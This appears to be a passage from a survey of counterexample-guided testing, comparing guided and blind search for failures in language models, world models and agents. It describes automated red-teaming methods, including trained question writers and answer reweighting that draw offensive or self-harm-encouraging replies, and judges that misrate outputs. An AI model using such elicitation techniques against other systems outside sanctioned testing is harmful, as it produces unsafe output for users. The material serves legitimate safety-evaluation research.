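Clarke and colleagues locate the exact source of a false alarm. In one example, they merge states 1 to 12 into four groups of three, and the simplified model predicts a path through all four. The real design can reach the third group only at state 9, which doesn't lead to the fourth. State 7, in the same group, does lead to the fourth but can't be reached. State 8 can't be reached and doesn't lead to the fourth. The false path exists only because the model treats 7 and 9 as the same state. Any split that separates them removes the path permanently, whichever group state 8 joins.

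When the target is a language model, a person or another model has to guess what the failures have in common. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, for example, a model explains what was wrong with its last hypothesis before proposing the next. Rahn and colleagues have a model list the attributes shared by the five highest-scoring questions, but those attributes need not be causes. One of their categories covers questions about survival tools for prison that also ask for a numbered list with brief descriptions. The numbering could be incidental, but it could also matter. Rahn and colleagues report that one target was far more likely to predict that AI will rule over humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

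Their method tests its guesses by dropping attributes at random, generating questions from the shorter descriptions, and keeping any question that scores among the top five. An attribute that makes no difference should therefore tend to disappear. But the model that writes the descriptions receives only the questions with the worst answers. It never receives a nearly identical question that got a good answer, which is the kind of result from which the guided tester of the booking assistant learned most about the cause.

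A tester can also remove any error from a description by adding "except in this case", but the exception gives no information about other cases. The instructions in *The Counterexample Game* forbid repairs that only list exceptions. A formal method can tolerate such repairs because the design has a finite number of states, so the splitting must end, but exceptions can be added to a free-text description without practical limit. Revisions can also undo earlier progress, so *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* records what each revision breaks as well as what it fixes. In abstraction refinement, a split only removes behaviour from the model, so an old false alarm can't come back.

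Engineers can recover much of this when they can translate a specification into logic. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested language models on 65 questions about what a medical machine must do in a given state, and checked each answer with a solver, a program that decides logical statements. Also giving the model a concrete state in which its answer failed raised the result by 18.5 percentage points over only telling it which requirement it had violated. A solver can produce such a state only if the requirements are already written as formulas.

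### A category in which half the members pass

Suppose a tester draws 16 questions from a category, runs each once and gets eight bad answers. The failing questions may share a feature that the description leaves out, or every question in the category may get a bad answer half the time. The tester should split the category in the first case and leave it alone in the second, but can't tell which case it is from one answer per question.

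Repeating a few questions can show whether a hidden feature or chance decides the outcome. Suppose the tester runs eight questions five times each. If a hidden feature decides, each question will give five identical results. If the two outcomes are equally likely on every run, a question has only a one in sixteen chance of giving five identical results, and the tester should expect about five of the eight questions to split 3–2 and most of the rest to split 4–1, in either direction. A judge that makes the same mistake every time would also give identical results, so someone still has to read the answers.

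Rahn and colleagues score a category by its average over 16 questions, with one answer each. This suits their aim of estimating how often the category fails, because a new question usually adds more information than a repeat, but it suits refinement less well. For the prison category, they print three questions with nearly the same wording. Two answers included illegal items, while the third recommended mental resilience and trustworthy relationships. With one answer per question, nobody can tell whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

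A formal method would have to split a group of questions that mixes failures with good answers if the group caused a false alarm. A developer who wants to know where users will run into trouble can use the group as it is, since a type of question that goes wrong half the time needs fixing whatever the exact cause. Any claim about the group has to be about its failure rate, so that a single good answer doesn't refute it.

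### A judge that errs where the search looks

A judge can be accurate on ordinary output but unreliable on the output that a search collects. The eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 responses (11%), but those 112 included 39 of the 48 responses (81%) that the human annotator marked as failures.

The errors also cluster by topic. One classifier missed 16 of the 26 marked failures of the model Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation. A search guided by this classifier would get little reward for testing misinformation, where many of the failures were, and would move to other topics. OpenAI's moderation tool instead flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had not marked as failures, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A search guided by this tool would collect weapons requests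 that the model had correctly refused.

More tests would not expose the second mistake, because each new flag would seem to confirm that the target fails on weapons requests. That hypothesis predicts the judge's behaviour accurately but is wrong about the target. The false alarm rate in a random sample of outputs would not show how large the problem is either, because the search has moved to a region where the judge is less accurate. Any independent re-judging therefore has to use a sample from inside the category. To find failures the first classifier missed, the tester also has to sample outputs that the search skipped.

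### Stopping without a proof

The procedure of Clarke and colleagues always ends, because each refinement splits a group of states and no group can shrink below one state. It ends with either a real failure or a proof that the requirement holds, provided that any failure is a path or a loop. A large design can still exhaust the computer's resources first, but the engineer then knows that the search is unfinished.

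Testers of language models usually stop because their budget has run out. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), an early study in which one model wrote test questions for another, found tens of thousands of failures but "does not promise to find all critical oversights". A search can also stop improving while failures remain. Rahn and colleagues found that one of their methods settled quickly on categories that depended heavily on its starting point, so they ran 15 separate searches each time and kept the best result. Failures can be missed even when the judge makes no errors. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, answers that passed every sampled test could still fail under further probing.

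### Whether the loop is still useful

Without these guarantees, the steps of a search no longer support one another as they do in abstraction refinement. Clarke and colleagues can rely on a refinement because the check before it was conclusive, and on the final proof because the model covered the whole design. In a loop built from words and ratings, a wrong verdict can lead to a wrong description, which sends the next tests to the wrong place, where the same judge scores them. Further rounds may reinforce the error, so the tester has no general reason to expect the description to become more accurate.

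But finding a failure requires much less than proving there are none. If people confirm that an answer breaks the specification, the failure is real, even if the reasoning that led to the question was poor. ARIsTEO, the surrogate loop of Menghi and colleagues, already works with only some of the guarantees. It has a formula, a proper distance score and a conclusive check. But its surrogate can miss failures, refitting the surrogate may not remove a false alarm, and the loop stops after a set number of runs. On the public models, its average success rate was still 24 percentage points higher than a direct search's.

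Rahn and colleagues provide evidence that a loop can work without any of the guarantees. They allowed each search 102,400 questions to the target, and both their methods found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did for every target and principle tested. The scoring model that guided the searches also scored the results, so a category could score highly either because the target's answers were worse or because the scoring model misjudged them. The examples they print look like real violations, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was genuine.

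## Experiments on whether language models can learn from counterexamples

Some automated testers now use a language model to run the whole test loop. The model forms a hypothesis about the target, chooses the next test, judges the result and revises the hypothesis. When such a tester finds nothing, it is hard to tell which step went wrong, so researchers have measured the steps separately, mostly on puzzles and programs with known answers.

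### Proposing hypotheses and choosing tests

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) tested models on Zendo, a game in which the player tries to infer a hidden rule, such as "the majority of blocks are red". The player sees one arrangement of coloured blocks that obeys the rule, then builds seven more, learning after each one whether it obeys the rule. Finally, the player classifies eight unseen arrangements, half of which obey the rule, so guessing gets four right on average.

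GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, proposed rules in English, and a second model translated them into code. The method kept a small pool of rules, asked the model to revise the worst-fitting ones after each experiment, and scored 6.55 out of 8. An earlier method, from Qiu and colleagues among others, had the model refine its rules on a whole batch of results at once and scored 6.18. A language model that played the game directly scored 4.60.

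The researchers then kept this way of revising rules and changed how the experiments were chosen:

| Source of each experiment | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The language model's own choice | 4.72 |
| A random generator | 5.84 |
| The best of ten suggestions from the language model | 6.55 |
| The best of ten suggestions from the random generator | 6.55 |

In the last two rows, a program picked the suggestion with the highest expected information gain. Suppose four rules are still possible and equally likely. An arrangement that fits all four gives the player no information, because the answer is already certain. One that fits two always eliminates half the rules, a gain of one bit. One that fits three gains 0.81 bits on average.

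The model's own choices did worse than blind search, even though the model had access to the current rules. Choosing tests by information gain did better than blind search, and it made no difference whether the model or the random generator suggested them. People had designed that generator by hand, so it was not naive. These results favour letting the model propose hypotheses and having an ordinary program choose between tests. But the program must be able to compute what each hypothesis predicts for each test, which was possible here because code could apply any rule to any arrangement.

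### Testing outside the hypothesis

Newer experiments build on a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and proposes other triples to find out what it is. The rule is "any increasing sequence". A player who suspects "even numbers rising by two" will get a yes for 8, 10, 12 and for every other triple that fits this hypothesis. Only a triple that doesn't fit it, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that it is too narrow. When a hypothesis is too broad, however, triples that fit it can refute it.

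The tester of the booking assistant faced the same problem: more month-crossing French requests could never have shown whether Spanish ones failed too.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 80 such games on each of eleven set-ups, with up to 45 tests per game. Three models were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Success rates ranged from 6% for a small model without reasoning to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Set-ups that more often tested cases outside their own hypothesis tended to succeed more.

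The researchers also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first told the model to take a property of its last test and build a test with the opposite property. The second asked it to describe both the hidden rule and the rule's complement. The paper reports that such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but its detailed results show that these averages cover only the six set-ups with reasoning. The five without reasoning averaged 19% with neither instruction, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

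Success also depends on more than seeking refutations. The three models were more successful with reasoning switched on, even though a smaller share of their tests then contradicted their own hypothesis.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. For example, the player might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule is "animals". The best of 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75 of 100 games. About 27% of its tests fitted its current hypothesis, compared with 66–82% for the models without reasoning. Each model also judged the tests and guesses in its own games. These judgements were mostly 85–95% accurate, and the errors had no clear effect on success, although a person checked only one test and one guess per game.

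These games reward testing inputs that don't fit the hypothesis because their designers chose opening examples that suggest too narrow a rule. A tester with a hypothesis about which inputs fail also has reason to test inputs that do fit it, since the next failure is most likely to be among them. The tester still needs to try other inputs to find how far the problem extends. How to divide the tests between the two depends on whether the tester wants more failing runs or a better description of the failures, and neither game measures this tradeoff.

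### Producing a counterexample

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find an input that makes a subtly wrong program fail. Their benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 incorrect submissions to programming contests. The model reads the problem and the faulty program, then writes code that prints an input. The model succeeds if the input is valid and the faulty program's output differs from that of a correct solution.

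The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 8.6% of the programs when asked directly. Sinha and colleagues estimate from its contest rating that it could solve about 49% of the same problems itself. Showing it a correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3%, so knowing the right answer was usually not enough for it to find the mistake.

Feedback had no consistent effect. When the models could run code up to ten times and see the results, DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%, but o3-mini's fell from 8.6% to 6.8%. With 324 programs, either change could be due to chance.

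The researchers also told the models to use randomised search. Each model wrote a generator of random inputs and a slow but simple solution, and a program compared this solution with the faulty one until their outputs differed. In a second version, the search used the official correct solution for the comparison:

| Model | Asked directly | Random search, model's own solution | Random search, correct solution |
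|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4% | 4.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.9% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| o3-mini | 8.6% | 8.3% | Not reported |

The highest score in the study, 15.1%, came from a model without extended reasoning that used random search with a reliable judge. The search did not use the results of earlier tests, although the model could read the faulty program before writing the generator. When the models had to supply their own judge, about 35% of attempts ended in a false counterexample, and mistakes in the model's slow solution caused 86% of those.

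REFUTE can't show whether reasoning beats blind search on faulty programs in general. Sinha and colleagues started with 403 programs and removed 58 (14%) because they failed within a minute on random inputs from a generator written without sight of the faulty code. Blind search of that kind therefore scores close to zero on the remaining programs.

The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Two papers, *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (2026) and *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), still quote the original figure of under 9%. Training can improve models' ability to produce counterexamples, at least in mathematics. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports that a model trained to produce formal counterexamples solved 63 to 95 more problems than its strongest competitor on each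 of three benchmarks, with one attempt per problem.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gave much newer models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each one first, and two stronger OpenAI models, ending with GPT-6 Astra Pro, tried those that remained. Together they proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. A new instance of the same model accepted 84% of these answers, but no experts checked them, so how many are correct is unknown.

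Some of the models' counterexamples contradicted the wording of a conjecture but probably not its intended meaning, even though the models had been told to read each conjecture as it was intended. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. The people who wrote those conjectures had probably assumed that such cases didn't count. A tester working from a written specification can expect the same problem, because a search may return many cases that break a badly worded rule but few that matter to the people who wrote it.

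### Learning from supplied counterexamples

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* removes the difficulty of finding counterexamples. The learner, a language model, tries to infer a regular expression, and the teacher is a program that is given this expression. The program converts the expression and the learner's guess into automata, computes exactly where they differ, and returns strings from the difference, labelled as matching or not.

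The difficulty depends mainly on how deeply the expression nests its repetitions. For example, "ab, repeated any number of times" has depth 1, and repeating a pattern that contains it gives depth 2. The table shows success rates for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with 21 runs in each cell:

| Information for the learner | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelled strings | 52% | 14% | 19% |
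| Individual counterexamples | 86% | 38% | 38% |
| Grouped counterexamples | 86% | 71% | 62% |
| Grouped counterexamples, with reflection and repair | 100% | 86% | 76% |

The first two rows almost directly compare blind and guided choice of examples. Both methods could use up to about 3,000 strings, and counterexamples at least doubled the success rate at depths 2 and 3. The method in the second row also had no instruction to prefer short expressions, but removing that instruction from the full method made little difference.

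Grouping combines counterexamples that reveal the same mistake. For example, the pattern S[0-9]#run stands for ten strings, including S2#run and S8#run. At depths 2 and 3, grouping helped about as much as switching from random strings to counterexamples. A tester could similarly report failures to the model in groups, but a tester usually can't prove that all members of a group belong together, as this teacher can.

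In reflection, the model reviews its previous reasoning to find what went wrong. In repair, a program checks whether the new guess is valid and fits every example so far, and returns it to the model if not. This check is needed because the model often proposed expressions that contradicted examples in its instructions. At both depth 2 and depth 3, success fell to 67% without repair and was 76% without reflection. On a second, more realistic set of expressions, the method did better without reflection at the hardest level (89% against 78%), so the value of reflection is uncertain. Asking for ten candidate expressions at once and keeping the best did not help.

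A stronger model depended less on counterexamples. At depth 2, GPT-5.4 with its highest reasoning setting succeeded 71% of the time with random strings and 95% with the full method, while gpt-oss-120b improved from 14% to 86%. The advantage of guided examples may therefore shrink as models improve, or it may appear mainly on harder problems. At depth 4, GPT-5.4 reached 86% with the full method, but the paper gives no result for it with random strings.

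### Judging counterexamples

The teacher in that experiment never returned a false counterexample. In *The Counterexample Game*, models attack and repair definitions of everyday concepts. For example, a stressed professional poker player is a counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun", because poker is still a game when it isn't played for fun. Nobody can guarantee that every counterexample to such definitions is correct.

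Five people with training in philosophy, including the paper's two authors, rated 60 counterexamples produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On average they judged 32% valid, while the same model, acting as judge, accepted 60%. Of the 300 comparisons between a person's rating and the model's, 96 were cases where only the model accepted the counterexample and 12 were cases where only the person did. If the people were right, the model accepted about 88% of the valid counterexamples and about 47% of the invalid ones.

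The 47% depends on which rounds the counterexamples come from. People rated counterexamples from early rounds, and from the sixth round on the model accepted only 17–30% of all counterexamples. The human ratings are also an inexact standard, since any two raters agreed on only 57–78% of the cases. For instance, four of the five raters rejected the claim that children's make-believe is a game without rules, while the fifth found it plausible.

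Each false counterexample leads to a repair that the definition doesn't need. In chains of 50 rounds shared between three models, the judge's accuracy rating for the definitions improved only in the first two rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95, mostly because the models added special cases, and the share of counterexamples accepted fell from 48% to 9%. Showing the models all earlier counterexamples and repairs made almost no difference. These results suggest that testers would do better to have people confirm a counterexample before the model revises its hypothesis, and to start again from a short hypothesis after a few repairs.

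### From exact answers to uncertain ones

No study here measured all these abilities in one model on one task, so their success rates can't be combined to predict how well a model would do the whole job. A model may revise well but rarely find a counterexample to revise from, or find many but accept false ones. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* gives a small example of how a separate skill can fail to improve overall results. It applied falsification checks to programs written by small code models, and the checks did not make the final answers more accurate. The only gain came from a better way of extracting the program from the model's reply.

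Most of these tasks also give the same reliable answer every time a test is run. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and a test would certainly fail under one and certainly pass under the other. A single run then gives one bit of information, which is enough to decide between them. If the test would instead fail once in twenty runs under the first hypothesis and never under the second, a single run gives only 0.025 bits on average, about a fortieth as much. A program that selects tests by information gain can still rank such tests correctly, but only if it has realistic failure rates for each hypothesis.

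Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried a version of their method that allowed for exceptions to each rule. In this version, choosing experiments by information gain improved the score over random experiments by 0.32 points, compared with 0.71 without the allowance. The hidden rules had no exceptions, so allowing for them could only hurt in that experiment. A tester needs to allow for exceptions when testing a language model that fails one time in twenty.

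## Experiments that search for single failing inputs

In many experiments on learned systems, the tester searches for individual inputs, conversations or scenarios that fail, without trying to describe what the failures have in common. After each test, the tester gets a rating or verdict and can use it to pick or write the next test.

### From sampling to trained question writers

In 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* compared four ways of using one language model to write test questions for another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a reply counted as a failure if a smaller classifier labeled it offensive.

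The simplest method was blind. The researchers gave the model the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and sampled half a million different continuations. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them, or 18,444 failures. The other three methods learned from these results:

- **Few-shot generation.** Before writing each new question, the model read five of the earlier ones. The draw strongly favoured questions that had gone badly. If the classifier had put the chance of an offensive reply at 90% for one question and 10% for another, the first was about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn.
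- **Supervised learning.** The researchers trained the model further on the questions that had produced failures.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote questions, earned a reward that grew with the offensiveness of the reply, and adjusted itself to earn more. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from its starting point.

With a weak penalty, the model trained by reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, about eleven times the rate for blind sampling. But its questions repeatedly targeted one weakness, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Few-shot generation had a higher failure rate than blind sampling and about as much variety. Supervised learning reached a failure rate similar to that of few-shot generation, but with less variety. With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning roughly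 matched questions written by paid human testers in both failure rate and variety.

The guided methods also produced questions less like ordinary conversation. Only 2.3% of the blind questions were offensive, compared with up to 19% of those generated after reinforcement learning and 36% of those written by human testers. A developer who mainly worries about polite users might learn more from the failures that the blind questions exposed.

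All four methods used the same model, so differences in writing ability can't explain the results. However, few-shot generation differs from blind sampling both because the model sees examples and because those examples are mostly failures. Showing the model five randomly chosen earlier questions would have separated these effects.

The budgets are also hard to compare. The researchers evaluated 2,598 questions from each method, the number available from the human testers. That count excludes the half a million runs that the guided methods learned from and the runs used in reinforcement learning. A tester with only 2,598 runs would have had about 96 failures to learn from. The comparison therefore measures how well the trained question writers performed, not whether training them was worth the extra runs.

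### Forecasts that go wrong

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change after a series of actions. A robot can use one to compare plans before it moves, so a bad forecast can make it choose a bad plan. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches for situations in which the forecasts are badly wrong.

Their main target predicts what will happen when a simulated agent pushes a block towards a goal. Each test is a set of starting positions for the agent, the block and the goal. Six coordinates with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations. The researchers remove those that start with objects too close together, which leaves 12,016.

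The researchers scored each combination by running it with eight random seeds, averaging the four largest forecast errors, and subtracting a penalty if too little happened in the simulation. A score of 1.60 or more counted as a failure. They ran each search method 64 times, and each run could test 64 combinations, about 0.5% of the total.

The standard guided method, GP-UCB, is a form of the Bayesian optimisation that Elimelech and colleagues tried on their learned driver. Its statistical model predicts each combination's score and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The method tests the combination with the highest sum of predicted score and a fixed multiple of the uncertainty. If the multiple is 0.35, a combination with a predicted score of 1.40 and an uncertainty of 0.10 has a sum of 1.435, while one with a predicted score of 1.35 and an uncertainty of 0.40 has a sum of 1.49.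 The method tests the second because it is more likely to turn out much worse than predicted. The method refits its statistical model, which is a surrogate, after every test, so this search reaches the third degree of guidance.

The researchers' own method, BasinLens, adds a local search. It considers the combinations that the statistical model favours, along with any that differ in only one coordinate from one of the four worst found so far.

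| Search | Searches that found a failure | Average of the highest scores found | Success rate averaged over 16 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.9% | 1.512 | 25.5% |
| GP-UCB | 40.6% | 1.547 | 47.4% |
| BasinLens | 54.7% | 1.572 | 57.2% |

Random search drew from the same 12,016 combinations, had the same budget and began with the same three tests as the other methods, so it is a good no-feedback control. BasinLens's lead over it is very unlikely to be due to chance. BasinLens's lead over GP-UCB at the 1.60 threshold could be due to chance (p = 0.061), although BasinLens also had a higher average best score than GP-UCB (p = 0.0027).

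The random searches give a rough estimate of how much the feedback helped. If 10.9% of them succeed within 64 tests, about 0.18% of the combinations are failures, or roughly 22 of the 12,016. A random search would then need about 440 tests to match BasinLens's success rate, so guided search would take less total effort even if each of its tests took almost seven times as much. The estimate is rough because only seven random searches succeeded. But fitting a statistical model to at most 64 results takes little time, so guidance was probably worthwhile.

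BasinLens's advantage over random search depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 1.60, it succeeded five times as often, but averaged over thresholds from 1.50 to 1.65, only a little more than twice as often. The worst input it found was on average just 4% worse than the worst that random search found.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether the failures were due to chance. In a smaller library, they used new seeds to re-test 24 combinations that BasinLens had selected. The average error measure was still higher than for the simulator's default starting position, but only by about 11% (1.311 compared with 1.186). They did not re-test combinations selected by the other methods, so this check can't be used to rank the methods.

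Guided search probably succeeded because bad forecasts were clustered, so it could look for more of them near combinations with high scores. On a grid of 3,510 combinations, the researchers took eight of the worst and measured the average error over each one and its immediate neighbours, again with new seeds. The average was 1.25, compared with 0.61 around combinations with middling scores and 0.55 around random ones.

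Guidance did not always help. On a grid of 431 combinations, the researchers counted how often a search found one of the worst 5% within 32 tests. Random search succeeded 82.8% of the time, slightly more than the standard version of BasinLens at 80.3%. Random search did well because 22 of the 431 combinations were targets, enough for 32 random tests to find at least one about 82% of the time. Two modified versions of BasinLens reached 96%, so using earlier results to guide the search could still help. In four studies of world models for Atari games, where the inputs were mostly short sequences of moves, either random search or the standard guided method did best.

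### Deciding which scenarios to run again

People testing an agent often start with a fixed list of scenarios. The agent may pass a scenario once and fail it the next time, so the testers have to decide which ones to repeat. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied this choice with 70 airline customer-service scenarios, such as changing a flight or cancelling a booking. They gave each scenario a harm weight, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action, and scored each search by the total weight of the failures it found.

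The method uses Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. For each scenario, the tester keeps two numbers, a and b, which both start at 1. A failure adds 1 to a, and a pass adds 1 to b. The two numbers define a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is and has an average of a/(a + b). Before each trial, the tester draws a random failure rate from every scenario's distribution, multiplies each rate by that scenario's harm weight, and runs the scenario with the highest result.

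Suppose a cancellation scenario has a weight of 5 and a payment scenario has a weight of 4. Neither has been run, so every failure rate is equally plausible for both, and the tester has a 60% chance of choosing the cancellation. If the tester runs the cancellation and it fails, its numbers become 2 and 1, and its average failure rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the tester then draws 0.7 for the cancellation and 0.6 for the payment in the next round, the weighted results are 3.5 and 2.4, so the cancellation runs again.

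Over all possible draws, that one failure raises the chance of choosing the cancellation from 60% to 79%, while a pass would have lowered it to 41%. The tester therefore concentrates on scenarios that have failed but still tries others, especially those with few results so far.

The full version of the method also looks at features of each scenario, such as whether it involves a payment. It uses results from all the scenarios to predict the failure rates of those it hasn't tried. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared it with several simpler policies:

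| Policy | Uses results | Uses harm weights | Total weight after 50 trials | Total weight after 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each scenario in turn | No | No | 62.2 | 858.0 |
| Random | No | No | 59.9 | 870.5 |
| Highest failure rate so far | Yes | No | 166.2 | 1,056.2 |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | Yes | 204.5 | 1,054.0 |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | Yes | Yes | 215.4 | 1,053.6 |
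| Best possible | – | – | 250.0 | 1,057.0 |

After 50 trials, the full method had found 3.5 times as much harm-weighted failure as taking the scenarios in turn. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the full method also used the harm weights, which the tester knew from the start. A tester without feedback could have used them too, for instance by running only scenarios with a weight of 5, but the study has no such baseline. The method in the third row comes closest to isolating feedback. It ignores the weights and chooses scenarios based on earlier results, except that one time in ten it chooses at random. Its total of 166.2 is 2.8 times the random policy's, so feedback probably accounts for most of the advantage.

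Maji and Ghose Chowdhury replayed 824 stored runs of an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instead of running the agent live. Each scenario had between 6 and 17 runs, and a policy that chose a scenario received one of its unused runs. By 700 trials, every policy had used 85% of the runs, and the guided ones had found nearly all the failures. Their lead over the other policies had to narrow, because all policies would reach the same total at 824. A live agent could go on failing the same scenario indefinitely, so the narrowing is little evidence of what would happen in long tests of a live system.

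The study also counts repeated failures of one scenario as separate successes. Multiplying its failures per dollar by the dollars spent gives about 22 failures for the in-turn policy after 50 trials and about 44 for the full method. The in-turn policy had run 50 different scenarios by then, so each of its failures came from a different one, but the full method's 44 could have come from far fewer scenarios. A developer who needs to know which tasks go wrong might well have found the in-turn policy more useful.

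This agent also failed in more than 40% of its runs. Under the break-even rule, guidance should help little in finding a first failure when failures are this common. Feedback helped here mainly because it steered trials towards scenarios that fail repeatedly. The full method used only 2.8% of its first 50 trials on scenarios that never failed in any stored run, while the in-turn policy used 34%. Re-running a failing scenario is useful for some purposes, such as measuring how often an irreversible mistake occurs, but that is a different aim from finding new failures.

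### Revising questions and reweighting answers

BLOOM, an auditing tool from Anthropic, tests a language model for a behaviour described in a sentence. A second model, the auditor, invents scenarios in which the behaviour might appear, plays the user in a conversation with the target, and rates each transcript from 0 to 10. In an extension called BLOOM-WILT, the auditor holds several conversations for each scenario and revises its approach based on earlier transcripts and their ratings. The extension also reweights the target's choice of words so that answers showing the behaviour come up sooner than the target's other plausible answers.

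Only the revision of questions is guided search, because the reweighting does not use the results of earlier tests. The reweighting also changes how the target produces its answers, which requires access to the probabilities the target assigns to each word.

Across four small models and eight behaviours, BLOOM-WILT got higher average ratings than BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations. An ablation, which tests the parts of a method separately, shows where the improvement came from. It used one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, and one behaviour, encouraging self-harm, with 100 scenarios. All the methods except the first had the same amount of computing:

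| Method | Average rating, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| Several independent conversations, keeping the worst | 51.0% |
| Revised questions | 66.2% |
| Reweighted answers | 99.5% |
| Both changes | 100% |

The independent conversations are the natural baseline for revised questions, because both methods get several tries at each scenario. Revision raised the average rating by 15 percentage points over this baseline. The revision method also had the auditor plan a strategy for each conversation, so part of this gain may come from planning rather than from the earlier results. Compared with a single conversation, the gain would have been 43 points, mostly from the extra tries.

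Reweighting alone accounts for almost all of the rise from 51% to 100%, so most of the rise is not evidence that feedback helps. The result also doesn't mean that users would often receive such answers. Reweighting produces examples of what the target could say, which a developer can study or use in training.

Two other methods in the same comparison also used the target's responses to search for better questions, but they reached 32% and 34%, well below the independent conversations. Only one of the three feedback methods therefore did better than independent conversations, even though all three used the same auditor, scenarios and computing budget.

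These percentages are average ratings from a model judge, not failure rates. Keeping the worst-rated of several conversations also selects for the judge's mistakes, so some of the increase over a single conversation may not be real.

### Written tests against fixed prompts

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies Thompson sampling to 12 categories of risk instead of individual scenarios. The categories include invented facts and needless refusals as well as unsafe actions. In each round, the system chooses a category, and a language model writes a new test after reading a summary of earlier tests and results. Another model judges the target's response. The system had 1,000 rounds to test text-only models and 3,200 to test agents with simulated tools.

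The baseline sends prompts from existing test collections to the target unchanged. The same model judges the responses. The adaptive system found a higher overall failure rate for every target with a baseline. The gap was widest for agents, where the baseline prompts produced almost no failures.

This comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from feedback, because besides having no memory of earlier results, the baseline also lacks the choice of categories and the model that writes new tests.

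Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on which model writes the tests. Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried every pairing of seven models as test writer and judge. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77% across the 49 pairings, compared with 0% to 5.5% for the stored prompts under the seven judges. The choice of test writer explained 73.9% of the variation between pairings, and the choice of judge explained 5.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 58% as a test writer, while none of the other six averaged more than 26%. All 49 pairings used feedback, so the differences between test writers come from how well each model writes tests and uses that feedback.

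The choice of judge still had a large effect on some pairings. With GPT-5.5 writing the tests, the failure rate was 28% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged and 77% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did. The judge's verdicts also steer later tests, so the two searches didn't produce the same set of responses. The gap could reflect different judging standards, different tests or both.

Adaptive search can also miss failures that a fixed set of stored prompts finds. When Zhang and colleagues grouped results by the ability under test, the adaptive system found no tool-use risk in four of the seven targets, although the stored prompts had found some in all four. They warn that such zeros don't prove a system safe and that the number of tests may differ between the two conditions. Testers can avoid losing such findings by running both methods, and the stored prompts need no test writer.

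### Choosing which word to change

Chen and Besenk (2026) compare guided and random choices more closely in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. They test small language models that classify film reviews by sentiment, news stories by topic and software reports by type. The tester takes a text that the model classifies correctly and changes it slightly while keeping its meaning. If the model then gives a different answer, the test has found a failure.

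The tester uses guidance to choose which word to change. It hides each word in turn, runs the target again and records the drop in the target's confidence as that word's score. Suppose the target classifies "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" as a positive review with 95% confidence. If its confidence drops to 60% without "superb" and to 93% without "plot", the scores are 0.35 and 0.02, so the tester changes "superb". A larger language model rewrites the text with a weaker word, such as "good". Two automatic checks then reject rewrites that change the meaning or read unnaturally.

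In the control, the same language model changes a word chosen at random, and the same checks apply. The table shows average results for 12 combinations of four targets and three types of text:

| Change to the text | Guided choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken or remove a word | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Add distracting words | 2.76% | 2.67% |

Each rate is the share of changed texts that pass the checks and alter the target's answer. For weakened words, guidance increased the rate by about 18%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), and the rate was higher with guidance in 11 of the 12 combinations. For added words, guidance made no clear difference.

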